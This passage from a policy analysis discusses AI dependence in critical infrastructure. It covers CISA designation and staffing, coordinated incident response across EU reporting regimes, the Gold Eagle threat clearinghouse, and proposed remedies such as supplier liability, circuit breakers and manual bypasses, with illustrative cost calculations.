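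The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from late November, likewise presents protection as a coordinated job for the whole government, including modernising federal systems. Andersen's remarks are still the clearest official answer on designation. They effectively rule out designating AI as a sector, but imply that the equipment it runs on would probably qualify.

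Either approach needs a capable agency. CISA lost about a third of its staff during the first year of the Trump administration (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). The government promised in June to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. The agency has also reduced its help to operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Officials have left CISA out of their public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the task force could struggle to work with operators as a result.

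Designation would mainly reduce the danger from attacks on AI suppliers, including attacks that take a model offline. It would do little about an agent that misinterprets its instructions, and it would not stop a government from ordering a model's withdrawal. Designation would cost little, but the staff needed to make it useful would be expensive. If CISA took on another sector without more staff, water and power companies could get less help than they do now.

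### Responding together

Some failures will reach several operators at once, however good the prevention. Isaak Mengesha argued in 2026 that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the ability to coordinate when prevention fails. He proposed borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations make commitments in advance, agree on shared procedures and keep a standing body to act through.

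The EU's reporting rules illustrate the problem. A faulty update to one AI model could affect a bank and a water company on the same morning.

| Who reports | To whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, under DORA | Its financial supervisor | 4 hours after judging the incident major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| Water company, under NIS2 | The national cyber authority | 24 hours after noticing it |
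| Developer of model M, under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days after learning of its model's role |

The bank, the water company and the developer could all report on time without any official noticing that their reports are connected. The bank may name vendor A's product and the water company may name vendor B's, because neither knows that both products contain model M. The developer's report could link them, but it may arrive two weeks later. A shared reporting desk could compare the reports on the first day if vendors had to name the model inside each product. This arrangement would cost little compared with a long outage, but it would put a lot of sensitive information in one place.

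S&P Global reports that on 14 July 2026 the US administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to give government and private defenders a ranked list of threats and repairs. The list could help operators work through the backlog of software flaws. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the June order provided no new money and that the Treasury, which leads the project, hadn't specifically requested any for 2027. It also warns that the collected information could attract attackers.

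Gold Eagle addresses attacks and isn't designed to decide which of five grid operators should disconnect a shared assistant first, or which should get the vendor's help first. The operators would have to agree on this beforehand. A similar agreement in June 2026 could have specified which hospitals and utilities would keep temporary access to a model during a government shutdown, and for how long.

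Mengesha argues that such arrangements are rare because a few organisations bear the costs while many share the benefits. Suppose a standing response team costs $5 million a year and saves each of 200 operators $100,000. The total saving is $20 million, but no single operator would pay for the team, and the developer would gain little from it. A government could charge each operator $25,000 to fund the team and leave all of them better off. The team would help with all three routes to harm, because operators have to isolate, replace or restore a system whether the problem came from an attacker, an agent or a supplier.

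### Making dependence more expensive, or cheaper to escape

Cecchetti and colleagues, whose ESRB report traced how AI worsens the sources of systemic risk, also propose remedies for finance. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would help with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on financial products that use AI | Hidden dependence on a model | Little money, but a label that doesn't name the model can't reveal a shared one |
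| "Skin in the game", so that suppliers and users bear some of the losses | Careless agents and unreliable suppliers | Higher prices, and small suppliers may leave the market |
| Stronger circuit breakers, which pause trading | Trading agents that all sell at once | Investors who need cash can't sell during the pause |
| Adjusted capital and liquidity requirements | Losses from any of the three routes | Banks may have less to lend |
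| More staff and better technology for supervisors | All three routes, by finding problems sooner | Salaries that compete with those at AI companies |

Making suppliers bear losses would probably do the most to change their behaviour. Suppose an outage costs a model's customers $100 million and the supplier refunds them $2 million in fees. The supplier has reason to spend up to $2 million to prevent that outage, although society would gain from spending far more. If it had to pay half of the losses, it would have reason to spend up to $50 million. But a small developer might not be able to insure against such a bill, and if it closed, its customers would move to the same few large companies.

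This idea transfers fairly easily to power and water, except that utilities would have to invest in spare equipment and trained staff instead of holding extra capital.

Pendleton and colleagues argue in their Carnegie study that operators and governments should make such investments now. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began to add in the 1990s and have struggled to secure ever since. They want AI to meet the resilience standards that engineers already apply to other technology in critical systems, before it becomes so embedded that changing course is too expensive. They also think the current boom in AI investment can cover the expense. Such standards could address all three routes if they covered security, agents' permissions and manual backups.

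Acting early can also waste money, because the technology may change and make some of the precautions useless. Suppose a water company can build a manual bypass into a new AI control system for $200,000, or add it later for $1 million. If it waits, its expected cost is $1 million multiplied by the chance that it will need the bypass. Building it now is cheaper if that chance is above 20%, even without counting the damage from a failure while the company waits.
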